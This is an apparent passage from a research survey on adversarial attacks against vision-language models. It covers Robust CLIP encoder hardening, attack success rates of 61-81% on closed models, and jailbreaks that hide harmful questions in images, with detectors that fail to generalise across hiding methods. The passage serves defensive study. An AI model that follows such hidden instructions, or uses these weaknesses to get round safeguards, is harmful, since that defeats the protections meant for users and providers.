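Most of these measurements concern classifiers. Adversarial training can be adapted to vision-language models by retraining only the image encoder, which many models share. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh, Croce and Hein did this in 2024 by looking for an encoder f that

minimises E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂² ],

where f₀ is the original encoder. An attacked picture should then get nearly the same embedding as the clean picture had before. This needs no labels, and the language model doesn't have to be retrained because the embeddings of clean pictures stay similar. The researchers reported that their targeted attacks on open models stopped working once they replaced the encoder. But they trained it against changes of only 2 or 4 levels, whereas the transfer attacks on closed models use 16.

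Providers of closed models rarely disclose how they defend against perturbed images, but tests on their services include any cleaning or filtering the providers apply. In Jia and colleagues' 2026 tests, between 61% and 81% of attacks still succeeded on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

Sun and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers hid harmful questions in innocent pictures and got language models to extract and answer them. In their own tests with harmful instructions as the hidden text, the best method recovered 98% of the instructions without error. The two best detectors had average F1 scores of about 0.97 on such pictures when trained on the same hiding methods. The average fell to between 0.10 and 0.30 when detectors trained to find hidden pictures were tested on hidden text, or the reverse.
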